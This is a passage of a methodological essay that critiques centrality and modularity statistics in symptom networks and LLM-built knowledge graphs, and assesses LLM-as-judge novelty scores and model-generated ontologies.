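Some researchers now treat the lower cutoff as sufficient. *Comorbidity network characteristics of depressive and anxiety symptoms*, a study of patients with spinal cord injury, reports coefficients of 0.438 and 0.361 and notes that they exceed 0.25. This standard is lenient because, with a correlation of 0.7, one set of scores accounts for only about half the variance in the other, so the top symptom can change while the ranking still meets the cutoff.

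The coefficient also measures only sampling error, and a perfectly stable ranking can be useless for choosing a treatment. Suppose a hidden condition produces five symptoms that have no effect on one another and correlate with the condition at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Even with unlimited data, every pair of symptoms has a nonzero partial correlation, and the symptoms' strengths are 1.02, 0.80, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38. The ranking reflects how well each symptom indicates the condition, and relieving the top symptom would not relieve the other four. Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar made this objection in 2021, using simulations in which a symptom's strength was often redundant with its link to the hidden cause.

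Bringmann and colleagues give a simpler case with no hidden condition. If two symptoms both cause a third, the third can be the most central on all of Freeman's measures, yet treating it changes neither of the others. They also object that the formulas treat nodes as interchangeable, although suicidal thoughts are a more serious symptom than loss of interest in sex. And because the standard formulas can't handle negative links, analysts drop the minus signs and can no longer distinguish a symptom that worsens another from one that eases it.

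Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, used artificial systems with known causes to test how often a clinician would go wrong by treating the most central symptom. They generated systems of 10 to 50 variables in four types of network and at nine densities, simulated 5,000 observations from each, and estimated the undirected network. Then they compared five centrality measures with each variable's true causal effect, repeating every configuration 500 times. The rank correlations averaged between 0.3 and 0.5. In networks of 30 or more variables, the correlations for most measures fell as density increased and could turn negative. In most settings, picking the most central node found the most influential one no more often than picking at random. This is partly because the estimated network has no arrows, so a variable with many causes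 can look just like one with many effects.

Eigenvector centrality was the exception and tracked causal influence well, especially in large, dense networks. Like PageRank, it weights links to central nodes more heavily. Its advantage weakened when Dablander and Hinne drew the causal weights from a distribution centered on zero instead of 0.3. Their systems also had no feedback loops, whereas the network theory of depression is largely about symptoms that reinforce each other. The simulations therefore show that centrality isn't a generally valid proxy for causal influence, but they don't show how poorly it tracks causal influence in a real disorder.

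Studies of patients have had mixed results. Bringmann and colleagues cite one in which central symptoms predicted the onset of major depression better than less central ones did. In another, on social anxiety, degree had some predictive value, but the number of patients who reported a symptom predicted its importance better. Spiller and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, studied 710 patients with PTSD. They found that two measures that don't require a network, a symptom's average severity and how rarely patients reported it, were both more predictive than the symptom's expected influence, a version of strength that keeps the minus signs.

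Some researchers have responded by dropping closeness and betweenness and keeping strength. *Network analysis of problematic internet use* drops the other two as unsuitable for psychological networks, and *Network analysis of psychological capital* reports betweenness only as description. *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks* also omits both, and recommends examining alternatives such as eigenvector centrality as long as researchers don't choose them at random. These changes address instability but not the hidden-cause problem, since strength was the measure that failed there.

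Haslbeck and Fried instead report predictability, the share of a node's variance that its neighbors account for, in 25 datasets from 18 papers. Centrality is relative, so the top-ranked symptom in a network may still be one that its neighbors barely predict. Predictability reveals such cases, but it is also a measure of association and doesn't show which symptom causes which.

### When several measures agree

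When the same node leads on several centrality measures, the agreement supports the ranking less than it seems to. *The mediating role of college student psychological resilience* reports a network of 10 nodes and 25 edges in which "decisiveness" came first on degree, closeness and betweenness, and names it among the key nodes.

If no two nodes in a graph of *n* nodes are more than two steps apart, a node with *d* edges has *d* neighbors at distance 1 and *n* − 1 − *d* nodes at distance 2. Its distances add up to

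$$d + 2(n-1-d) = 2(n-1) - d$$

so closeness ranks the nodes exactly as degree does. The network with "decisiveness" comes very near to this. Its average distance is 1.49, which means that only two of its 45 pairs are three steps apart and none are further. Assuming that closeness counts steps there, as the average distance appears to, the node with the most edges was almost certain to lead on closeness too.

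PageRank is also closely related to degree. In a connected undirected graph, a random walker who never jumps spends time at each node in exact proportion to its degree, so only the jumps can make the two rankings differ. Betweenness is less closely related to degree, but a node with one edge always scores 0 and a hub has more chances to lie on a shortest path. Borgatti and Everett (2006) observe in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* that all three of Freeman's measures are highest at the center of a star.

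The measures would therefore tend to agree in a random graph too, so their agreement is poor evidence that the leading node matters. If a concept has many edges in the soil carbon map only because many papers mention it, its closeness and PageRank scores will mostly reflect those mentions as well. A concept with few edges and high betweenness is a more distinctive finding, but in an extracted graph, one missed edge can produce it.

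### When a ranking carries weight

A ranking can be good evidence if its author states what moves through the network and chooses a measure that fits. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes an approach that first defines a person's influence as the change in outcomes across the network when a health program reaches that person. It then examines the assumptions under which a centrality measure would match this influence.

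The edges have to be nearly complete as well as correct. For the soil carbon map, someone would need to read the sentences behind each bridge concept's edges and search the papers for direct links the software had missed between the clusters. Checking only the edges on the map cannot reveal a false bridge created by missing links.

The report should give a range for each rank. An agent can rebuild the graph from many random subsets of the papers and record how far each concept moves. If a concept ranks anywhere from 2nd to 60th, the report shouldn't call it the second most important bridge. Exact intervals are harder to get because Epskamp and colleagues found that ordinary resampling gives biased results for centrality. Jongerling, Epskamp and Williams (2022) compared Bayesian methods as a possible solution. Resampling the papers won't reveal an error that the extractor makes in all of them.

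The strongest support for a centrality ranking comes from a prediction that could fail. Bringmann and colleagues describe one that did, in research on criminal cannabis networks. Analysts used degree and betweenness to find the most influential members, but targeting those people didn't disrupt the network and sometimes made it stronger. Their many contacts had made them visible, and therefore vulnerable rather than powerful.

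The soil carbon agent could run a similar test. It would build the map from papers published up to 2020, name its twelve bridges, and predict that later papers connecting two clusters will use those concepts more often than other concepts with the same degree and number of mentions. Matching on mentions matters because simple counts did better than centrality in the studies of patients. If the twelve concepts do no better than their matches, the betweenness ranking has added no predictive value beyond degree and mention counts.

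## What do network statistics show when a language model built the network?

The checks described so far mostly start from a finished graph, but in an AI research agent's study, a language model usually builds the graph too. The graph's statistics may then reflect the prompt and the software more than the subject.

### From text to statistic

Turning text into a network finding takes six steps, each with a choice that can settle the result in advance.

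| Step | The choice | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choose texts | Search terms and databases | The clusters, if each subtopic has its own search |
| Extract concepts and relations | The model, the prompt and how much text it reads at once | The number of nodes, and whether links between distant passages appear |
| Merge synonyms | How alike two names must be to count as one concept | Fragments, hubs and bridges |
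| Build the graph | Which relations become edges, their direction, and whether small pieces stay in | Path lengths, and which nodes can have any betweenness |
| Compute statistics | The algorithm and its settings | The score and the groups |
| Write the interpretation | Names for clusters and meanings for scores | Whether any result could count against the claim |

The merging step alone can change a graph's highest possible modularity from nearly 1 to 0. Suppose an agent extracts ten relations from each of 20 papers on soil carbon. Each relation links the paper's own phrase for its soil carbon, such as "soil carbon in Iowa maize plots", to a factor that no other paper mentions. The agent could defensibly keep the 20 phrases apart or merge them into "soil carbon". Keeping them apart produces 20 separate stars with a modularity of 0.95, while merging them produces a single star with 200 edges,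 whose highest possible modularity is 0.

### Seven models, seven graphs

The choice of model matters about as much. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave seven language models the same instructions and the same text from papers on children's mental well-being. The models first extracted relations from three sentences at a time. They then split compound nodes, so that "perinatal, child, and family variables" became three nodes. Finally, they linked specific nodes to broader ones, such as a node about television at 12 months of age to "infant media exposure". The table shows five of the resulting graphs.

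| Model | Nodes | Edges | Share of nodes in the largest connected piece | Nodes linked to a broader concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11,920 | 8,947 | 2% | 135 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 9,301 | 7,321 | 6% | 1,305 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 9,570 | 7,879 | 33% | 1,164 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16,005 | 17,044 | 67% | 7,570 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12,486 | 13,789 | 73% | 4,506 |

Inaccuracy doesn't explain the spread between the graphs, because the two models with the highest accuracy grades for the first stage produced the extremes. GPT-5.4, graded 4.83 out of 5, built the most fragmented graph, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, graded 4.64, built the most connected one. Most of the models produced relations that were largely faithful to the papers. They differed in how finely they divided concepts and how readily they generalized, and the papers' text doesn't determine one right choice for either.

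These habits directly affect modularity. A graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges has at least *n* − *m* separate pieces, so the GPT-5.4 graph has at least 2,973. If each piece is treated as a group, modularity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of edges in the pieces, which is at least 1 minus the largest share. If no piece holds more than 5% of the edges, the score is at least 0.95. This bound doesn't guarantee a high score for Gemini-3.1-Pro's graph, because nearly three quarters of its nodes are in one piece. An agent could therefore report a literature split into thousands of separate groups if it used GPT-5.4, but a mostly unified one if it used Gemini-3.1-Pro.

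A reader also cannot pick the right graph by its shape. Chen and colleagues state that no single graph is correct in this setting, and that high connectivity can come from spurious links as well as good ones. When they repeated the extraction for one paper with two of the models, the quality grades changed by only 0.01 and 0.04 points on average. This suggests that the grades are stable, but graphs with similar grades can have very different structures, as the table shows. An agent can address this by building the graph with several models and reporting the range of each statistic.

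### One star per record

A study of a thesaurus shows how completely the rule for building a network can determine a statistic. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce organized knowledge from memory. One test used the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which sorts English words under 1,000 headings. Boudourides drew 30 headings at random and asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and cross-references under each. He then built one graph from the book and another from the model's answers, joining each heading to the words listed under it.

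The two graphs had modularity scores of 0.944 and 0.932. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that they were similar in topology even though they shared few words. The revised version attributes the scores largely to the prompt and the building rule, and the arithmetic bears this out. A heading joined to its words is a star. If there are *k* separate stars of equal size, each has 1/*k* of the edges, and

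$$Q = k\left[\frac{1}{k} - \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^2\right] = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

With 30 headings and equally long word lists, modularity is 0.967, whatever the words are. No other division scores higher, because each word's only edge leads to its heading. If half the headings have three times as many words as the other half, the score falls to 0.958. Words that appear under two headings lower it a little more. Thirty shopping lists with few items in common would score about as high as Roget's Thesaurus.

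The same rule determined the PageRank results. The edges run from heading to word, so a typical heading has no incoming edges and gets only the fixed amount *a* that every node receives. It passes on 0.85*a*, divided equally among its *L* words, and each word scores

$$a\left(1 + \frac{0.85}{L}\right)$$

A word on a list of 10 scores 1.085*a*, and a word on a list of 40 scores 1.021*a*. Ranking the words by PageRank therefore sorts them from the shortest list to the longest, and the revision reports a rank correlation of about −1 between PageRank and list length. The March version had described invented words rising to influential positions, but under this formula an invented word outranks a genuine one whenever its list is shorter.

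Betweenness was even less informative. A node has nonzero betweenness only if a path can enter and leave it. Headings normally have no incoming edges and words have no outgoing edges, so only headings that also appear in another heading's entry can qualify. Four nodes in one graph and three in the other scored above zero. The revision's discussion still lists centrality correlation and modularity comparison among the measures that expose structural differences, though its own analysis doesn't support this.

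Boudourides also dropped a classifier from the revision. In the March version, an answer was labeled a hallucination mainly when its text didn't match the reference closely enough, and the classifier was trained to predict that label from other measures of how closely the same two texts matched. Good predictions were almost guaranteed, because the label was defined from its own predictors. This is circular validation, a test that uses labels derived from the thing it is meant to check. The classifier assigned high hallucination probabilities to identifiers and citation counts, which Boudourides plausibly explained by saying that such facts require a database. But the classifier added nothing to the mismatch rates already in the paper.

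Several headline figures changed as well.

| Result | March version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Roget: nodes in both graphs as a share of nodes in either | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Roget: generated nodes not found in the book | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Philosophers: generated facts without support | over 93% in several fields | 40.4–89.6%, depending on the field |
| Publications: citations the model failed to give | 91.9% | 100% (0 of 638 matched) |

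The revision recomputed its results from saved records, so much of the change probably comes from different rules for reading and matching entries. Such rules can change a score greatly. In the test on 50 publications, the model usually gave the right year but put the date as January 1. Its F1 score for dates, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of right answers it found, was 0.10 with exact matching, 0.30 under the paper's standard rule, and 0.96 under a looser one.

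The prompt also limited the overlap with Roget by capping each list at 10 to 20 words. If the two revised Roget figures use the same matching, this cap left the book's graph with about 2.5 times as many nodes as the model's, so even perfect answers could have reached an overlap of only about 0.4. Some of the remaining gap comes from obsolete vocabulary. The model reproduced none of 262 obsolete terms, but failing to produce words from 1911 is weak evidence about how it organizes knowledge.

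One test in the revision did distinguish a real effect from a spurious one. Boudourides compared the generated words with the book's words for the same headings, then repeated the comparison with the headings shuffled. The overlap was 0.081 with the right headings and 0.0005 with the wrong ones. If the model had produced old-fashioned vocabulary regardless of the heading, the two figures would have been about the same. This is strong evidence that the generated words fit their headings, although a well-read person who had never read Roget would also pass the test.

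Other scores in the paper would benefit from a comparison like this. The model scored 0.70 for naming the type of each publication, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.82. Thirty of the 50 publications were articles, so answering "article" every time would have scored 0.60, which is inside that interval.

### A graph grown from its own latest concepts

Boudourides at least had a book to compare with. Buehler (2025), in *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks*, let a language model grow a graph with no source text and no reference. The model had earlier been trained on about 1,000 papers on biological and bio-inspired materials. Each round of the loop had four steps:

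1. The model answers a question, starting with a request to discuss an interesting idea in bio-inspired materials science, and sets out its reasoning as a small graph of concepts and relations.
2. A second prompt turns this graph into code, and the program adds any new nodes and edges to the overall graph.
3. A third prompt lists the latest concepts and relations and asks for a creative question about "a totally new concept" that includes at least one of them.
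4. That question starts the next round.

The loop ran for about 1,000 rounds over several days. A second graph came from about 500 rounds on impact-resistant materials.

| | General topic | Impact-resistant materials |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3,835 | 2,180 |
| Edges | 11,910 | 6,290 |
| Average degree | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Modularity | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| Average shortest path | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Clustering (how often a node's neighbors are linked to each other) | 0.136 | 0.143 |

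Buehler reports that the network organized itself into a scale-free form, meaning that its degrees follow a power law, with stable modularity and a growing number of bridge nodes. He takes this as support for the idea that "intelligence-like behavior" can emerge from the loop without supervision. Evaluating that claim requires knowing which of these results the loop would have produced regardless of content.

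Two of them follow almost directly from the third prompt. The prompt requires something new every round, so the number of nodes keeps growing, and Buehler reads this steady growth as evidence of open-ended discovery. The prompt also requires each question to reuse a recent concept, which helps keep the graph in one large piece.

The graph's modularity is 0.70, well above the usual baseline of a random graph, which would reach about 0.39 with an average degree of 6.2. But this graph would differ from a random one in any case, because the loop adds edges in small, dense batches that overlap with earlier ones.

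A chain with no content can be built in rounds. Each round adds four new nodes and links them to one another and to one node from the previous round, which makes ten edges. After 1,000 rounds the chain has 10,000 edges. Dividing it into 50 stretches of 20 rounds cuts 196 edges. That leaves 98% of edges inside the stretches, compared with 2% expected by chance, so *Q* is 0.96. Replacing 27% of the edges with links between random pairs of nodes, to imitate general terms that recur throughout, lowers *Q* for the same division to about 0.70.

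The chain's modularity is also stable. It is 0.67 after 250 rounds and barely changes while the graph quadruples in size. The chain has far more triangles than Buehler's graph and isn't a model of it, but it shows that modularity can stay near 0.70 without any knowledge domains. The two real graphs are consistent with this. One had a general topic and the other a narrow one, yet their scores differ by only 0.004, as one would expect if the loop mattered more than the topic.

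Buehler counts any node whose neighbors belong to more than one community as a bridge, and this definition largely guarantees that the number of bridges will grow. A modularity of 0.70 with 20 equal communities means about a quarter of edges run between communities. If those edges are placed at random, a node with six edges has an 82% chance of being a bridge. Most well-connected concepts are therefore bridges, and the number of such concepts rises as the graph grows.

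Average betweenness fell toward zero during the run, and the paper interprets the decline as a shift from a few dominant concepts to a more distributed and resilient network. For a connected graph with *n* nodes and an average shortest path of ℓ, however, the average of the standard normalized betweenness is exactly

$$\frac{\ell - 1}{n - 2}$$

The average betweenness is 0.031 with 100 nodes and an average path of 4, and 0.001 with 3,835 nodes and an average path of 5.2. As long as paths stay short, this average must fall as nodes are added, however centralized the network is. The highest betweenness of any single node also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.2. This decline is more informative, because in a growing star network the highest betweenness would stay at 1. But either an organizing intelligence or a supply of random links between distant batches could have produced it.

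Short paths aren't distinctive either. In a random graph of the same size and density, the average path length is roughly the logarithm of the number of nodes divided by the logarithm of the average degree, or 4.5 steps for the larger graph. The clustering is about 84 times the random value, but a procedure that adds small groups of interlinked concepts will create many triangles, which raise clustering.

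One trend probably comes from how the program recorded pairs of nodes. In each round, Buehler sampled 1,000 random pairs and counted those that had become connected since the previous round. The count settled at 500 to 600, which is hard to explain because the graph was already mostly connected and few pairs remained to be joined. The finished graph has over seven million pairs, so two samples of 1,000 will rarely share even one. If the program treated a pair with no earlier record as previously unconnected, the count would measure how many sampled pairs had a path between them.

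The results and the graph-analysis methods include no null model for modularity, bridges or any of these trends. Buehler acknowledges that more study is needed of how sensitive the structures are to parameter choices. A useful null model would add the same number of new and reused concepts in each round, but pick the reused ones at random, with probability proportional to their current number of edges. If the real graph's modularity and betweenness fell within the range of 1,000 such graphs, they would not be evidence that the model had organized knowledge. Running the loop on recipes or medieval law would be a cruder but easy check.

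A follow-up paper by Buehler introduced a "critical discovery parameter", which compares the disorder in the graph's connections with the disorder in the meanings of its concepts. The parameter settled at a small negative value, which the paper associates with continuous discovery. The two measures come from different kinds of data and have no obvious reason to be equal, so a steady difference between them isn't surprising in itself. Shuffling the concept names among the nodes would leave the connections unchanged and show what value to expect if meaning and structure were unrelated.

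### Testing for a power law

Buehler tested only one result, the scale-free claim, against an alternative. A network is scale-free if the share of nodes with *k* edges is proportional to *k* raised to the power −α, at least above some minimum degree. In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the usual procedure for testing this, which has three parts.

The first is to fit the curve. The analyst picks the minimum degree that makes the fitted curve lie closest to the data, then estimates α from the *n* nodes at or above it. For values that can vary continuously, the estimate is

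$$\hat\alpha = 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{k_i}{k_{\min}}\right]^{-1}$$

The second step is to check whether the power law fits the data well. The analyst generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits each one the same way, and counts how many lie at least as far from their own fitted curve as the real data do from theirs. If fewer than 10% do, the power law describes the data poorly. The third step is to compare the power law with other long-tailed curves, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

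Buehler fitted a power law and compared it with only one alternative, the exponential. For the larger graph, α was 3.0 and the log-likelihood ratio was 15.7, which makes the data about 6.5 million times as probable under the fitted power law as under the fitted exponential. But a likelihood ratio compares only the two hypotheses in it. An exponential tail drops so quickly that it fits almost any network with a few large hubs poorly, and a lognormal might have fitted as well as the power law. The paper reports neither that comparison nor a test of fit.

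The fit also covers only nodes with at least 24 edges. Because the average degree is 6.2, these nodes can make up at most 26% of the graph, and probably far less. In 2019, Broido and Clauset applied stricter tests to nearly 1,000 real networks and found that strongly scale-free networks are rare and that lognormals fit most networks as well as or better than power laws.

Even a confirmed power law would be weak evidence for the larger claim. In the simplest model of a growing network, each new node brings *m* edges and attaches them to older nodes in proportion to their degrees. All degrees add up to 2*mt* after *t* steps, so a node with *k* edges gains them at a rate of *k*/2*t*, and a node that arrived at step *s* has about

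$$k = m\sqrt{\frac{t}{s}}$$

The share of nodes with more than *k* edges is then *m*²/*k*², which corresponds to a power law with α = 3. Buehler names this process, preferential attachment, as the likely mechanism. It requires only that common concepts keep coming up, as words like "material" and "system" do in most technical writing.

### Ideas for materials

Buehler wants to generate ideas for new materials, and the graph may still be useful for that. A graph can prompt a good idea even if its modularity isn't meaningful or its edges aren't true. In one demonstration, a system of agents used a path through the graph on impact-resistant materials to propose a composite with carbon nanotubes, microcapsules that repair damage, and embedded sensors. Nobody has made this material, but the targets are for it to absorb more than 200 joules per square meter on impact, compared with 120 to 150 for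 conventional materials, and to recover 80% of its mechanical properties after minor damage.

The merging step left a duplicate in the path, which begins at "Impact Resistant Materials" and continues through "Materials" to "Impact-Resistant Materials". The graph's main subject therefore has two nodes that differ only by a hyphen. In another path, Buehler noticed two spellings of "Pollution Mitigation" and attributed them to a failure to merge nodes. Such duplicates lengthen paths and can create spurious bridges. A person looking for inspiration can ignore them, but betweenness and path-length calculations include them.

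The paper interprets the paths just as flexibly. An unexpected link from machine learning algorithms to impact-resistant materials could be an extraction error or a cliché, but the paper treats it as an intriguing suggestion about design. It also treats gradual gains in a concept's links as steady accumulation and sudden gains as breakthroughs, so it is hard to think of a pattern of growth that would have counted against the system.

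Buehler made one direct comparison, between an answer that drew on the graph and one that didn't. Both answered the same question about designing impact-resistant materials. The answer that used the graph scored higher on all four criteria: graph utilization, depth of reasoning, scientific rigor and innovativeness. The other answer could hardly win on graph utilization, so including that criterion tilted the overall score. The other three criteria are reasonable, but a single pair of answers isn't enough to separate the effect of the graph from ordinary variation between answers.

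A better test would give the same model either the real graph, the same graph with its edges rewired, a plain list of the graph's concepts, or nothing. The model would produce, say, 50 proposals in each condition, using the same amount of computing. Materials scientists would rate the proposals without knowing which condition each came from, and a laboratory would make and test a few of the best from each. If the rewired graph did as well as the real one, the pattern of connections would have added nothing. If the plain list also did as well, the benefit would come from the vocabulary, and the loop could still be worth running as an easy way to generate prompts.

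## What are scores and ontologies made by a language model worth?

An agent that needs to rank 50 proposals can have a language model rate them instead of asking materials scientists. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. The prompt usually defines each quality and sets a scale, and the judge replies with whole numbers. If it rates an idea's novelty 9, 9 and 8 in three runs, the agent can report the average as "novelty 8.7 out of 10".

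Reliability is whether the same idea gets the same score again, and validity is whether the score tracks novelty. One way to see the difference is to treat a score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise varies from run to run, but bias stays the same unless the model, the prompt or the wording of the idea changes. Averaging *n* runs divides the typical noise by √*n*, so 100 runs might reduce it from 0.6 points to 0.06. But if the judge overrates grandly worded ideas by two points, the average of 100 runs is still two points too high. Repeated runs of one model therefore test only reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the repeatability of judges extensively, but their construct validity much less.

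### Stable scores from unstable judges

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, measured how much novelty verdicts depend on the setup. The novel ideas came from papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, that had top ratings and whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel ideas came either from rejected ICLR papers with the opposite profile or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote each idea in one pass from the name of a field. A computer science professor judged 30 of the human–AI pairs, mostly ones that the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the labels every time.

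Six models judged the ideas one at a time, and each judgment was the majority vote of three calls. Their macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) ranged from 61 to 81 out of 100 on the human papers and from 65 to 89 when the weaker ideas were AI-generated. Using one call instead of three changed these scores by less than 5 points.

The prompt mattered far more. When the judges compared ideas in pairs, one prompt told them that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 points. Even if some labels are wrong, the verdicts are unstable, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. An agent that ran only one of these prompts, even 100 times, could report a steady score and miss the problem.

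Even with unlimited literature search, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts. Retrieval sometimes made judgments worse. In one case, a judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after seeing papers on each concept separately.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 541,000 judgments by 21 models, found that high repeatability often hides a severe bias toward answers in one position. A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly repeatable, but its choices contain no information about the answers.

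Agreement between different models is a better check, although models can share a bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average, but that average is unreliable because the people agreed so little. If two people's scores correlate at about 0.09, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three.

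### Human ratings and later outcomes

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) pairs 1,381 research ideas with related papers and human novelty scores from 1 to 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports results on these ideas for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were off by about one point on average. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would be off by only 1.2 points, and random guessing would earn a macro-F1 of about 20 out of 100. The best macro-F1 among the models was 17.1.

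The models rarely gave grades at either end of the scale. In Schopf and Färber's tests, no model correctly gave any idea the lowest grade, 1. Every idea without novelty therefore got a grade above 1, so a grade above 1 can't be evidence that an idea is novel.

LLM judges may also favor questions that models write. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers and asked models for new questions based on the same background. The LLM judges preferred the models' questions, especially when scoring both kinds together. Experts preferred the questions from the papers and found many of the generated ones narrow or tied to a single source.

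The judges' preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best of five generated questions competed against one from the authors. If all six were equally good and no scores tied, a generated question would rank first 83% of the time. The experts preferred the authors' questions, and that result is harder to dismiss.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. One model generated 200 ideas, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half from a topic name alone. A second model rated every idea three times. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match.

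For the 100 ideas based on the literature, this outcome score correlated at −0.29 with rated novelty, −0.22 with rated impact and +0.25 with rated feasibility. The negative correlation with novelty might be a good sign, since an idea that many people are about to publish is arguably less novel. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The result for impact is more damaging, because the outcome score was supposed to measure impact. But only one model served as judge, so others might do better.

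Some evidence favors model scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that one model's review scores correlated at 0.21 with papers' citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers' scores. These correlations correspond to about 4% and 2% of the variance in citations. The model may also have had an unfair advantage, because papers with five years of citations are old enough that its training text could include them and later discussion of them.

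### False precision and composite indices

False precision means reporting more digits than a measurement supports. Three whole-number scores can average 8.67 but not 8.5 or 8.8, so the decimal in "8.7" partly reflects the number of runs. An error of one point on a five-point scale equals about two points on a ten-point scale. With errors that large, scores of 8.7 and 7.9 are weak evidence of which idea is more novel.

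Agents often go further and combine several scores into a composite index, usually a weighted average. The weights can decide the result, as in this example with two ideas:

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact | Index with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Index with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | **7.2** | 6.9 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 | **7.2** |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, and the ideas are the same under both. Idea A leads only if three times the novelty weight exceeds three times the feasibility weight plus twice the impact weight, which is true of 30% of possible weightings. Even with the first set of weights, lowering A's novelty score from 9 to 8.5 puts B ahead. An agent should therefore report the separate scores and show how the ranking changes over a range of weights.

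A score's stated weights may also differ from its effective ones. Jiang's outcome score has a weight of 0.6 for citations and 0.4 for publication at a leading conference. Citations are rescaled so that the most-cited paper gets 1. Because citation counts are uneven, most papers probably end up near 0 on that part. The median score for the ideas based on the literature was 0.403, most likely 0.4 for the venue and 0.003 for citations. So the score mainly reflects whether a similar paper appeared at a leading conference.

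### What the COMPASS evaluation tested

Kizito and Nyambere (2026), in *Odin*, present a commercial system that guides AI agents through knowledge graphs. Its COMPASS score rates a path through the graph by multiplying six factors:

- how plausible a trained model finds the path's edges
- how important its nodes are, by a version of PageRank centered on the starting point
- how many communities its bridge nodes connect
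- how closely linked the communities it crosses are
- how common its relations are
- how recent its facts are

Kizito and Nyambere chose multiplication partly to avoid setting weights. But a factor that varies a hundredfold will outweigh one that varies by half, so each factor's range still acts as a weight. Choosing to multiply also affects rankings. Multiplying the three scores in the example above gives 270 for A and 384 for B.

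The paper's formula conflicts with its text in at least two places. According to the text, one factor reduces the influence of common relations, but in the printed formula that factor is 0.2 for a relation that makes up 20% of the edges and only 0.001 for one that makes up 0.1%. In the main case study, five insurance customers filed coordinated claims. The system rated this pattern as implausible, which should have lowered the path's score under the formula.

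The main evaluation used a healthcare graph with 2.3 million nodes. Three experts gave the patterns that Odin found an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for exhaustive search and 3.1 for PageRank alone. Odin examined about 1,900 paths instead of 125,000. Its rating fell to 3.1 without the plausibility factor and to 3.8 without the two community factors.

This is fairly good evidence that the search finds patterns experts value, and does so cheaply. The insurer also recovered $437,000 in the fraud case, an outcome that didn't depend on the score. But the evaluation didn't test whether higher-scoring paths are more valuable, or whether multiplying the factors works better than adding them. An agent can use COMPASS to decide where to look, but it has no basis for citing a path's score as evidence that a pattern is important.

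### What an ontology asserts

The soil carbon report also had an ontology with seven categories. The relations in an ontology are general claims that can be false. For example, if "biochar" is a subclass of "soil amendment", then all biochar must be a soil amendment, but some biochar is used in water filters. Nothing can be both "tillage" and "erosion control" if the two are disjoint, yet farmers plow along contours to reduce erosion.

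Anyone can make a tidy hierarchy for any subject, so tidiness is not evidence that the hierarchy's claims are true. Twenty concepts can form a single tree in 20¹⁹ ways, or about 5 × 10²⁴. All of these trees would pass a check for logical consistency, because subclass statements alone can never contradict one another.

Some software requires every ontology it produces to have a tidy structure. *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies* (Lisena, Plu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the French research institute EURECOM and the company LettrIA that places every class under one of seven fixed roots: material, agent, process, abstract entity, spatial region, temporal region and quality. A language model then adds intermediate classes to give the hierarchy several balanced levels. Ontologies of soil carbon and tax law would have the same seven roots, so a reader could learn nothing about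 either subject from the roots or the balance.

### Faults in generated ontologies

Lisena and colleagues also wrote a program that checks for 19 faults an ontology engineer had noticed in model-generated ontologies. They ran it on two ontologies from their pipeline, one with 361 classes drawn from company reports and one with 601 classes drawn from 30 short BBC documents. The table shows some of the results as shares of the classes or relations in each ontology.

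| Fault | Company reports | BBC documents | Flagged example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inconsistency | 0% | 0% | None |
| Class disjoint from its own parent | 0.3% | 0.5% | "Data provider" under "company" |
| Class under a conflicting parent | 8.0% | 8.7% | "Asset protection" under "wrongdoing" |
| Related classes left unconnected | 7.8% | 8.0% | "Resale policy" not under "policy" |
| Parent with only one subclass | 8.6% | 10.1% | "Building", with only "facility" under it |
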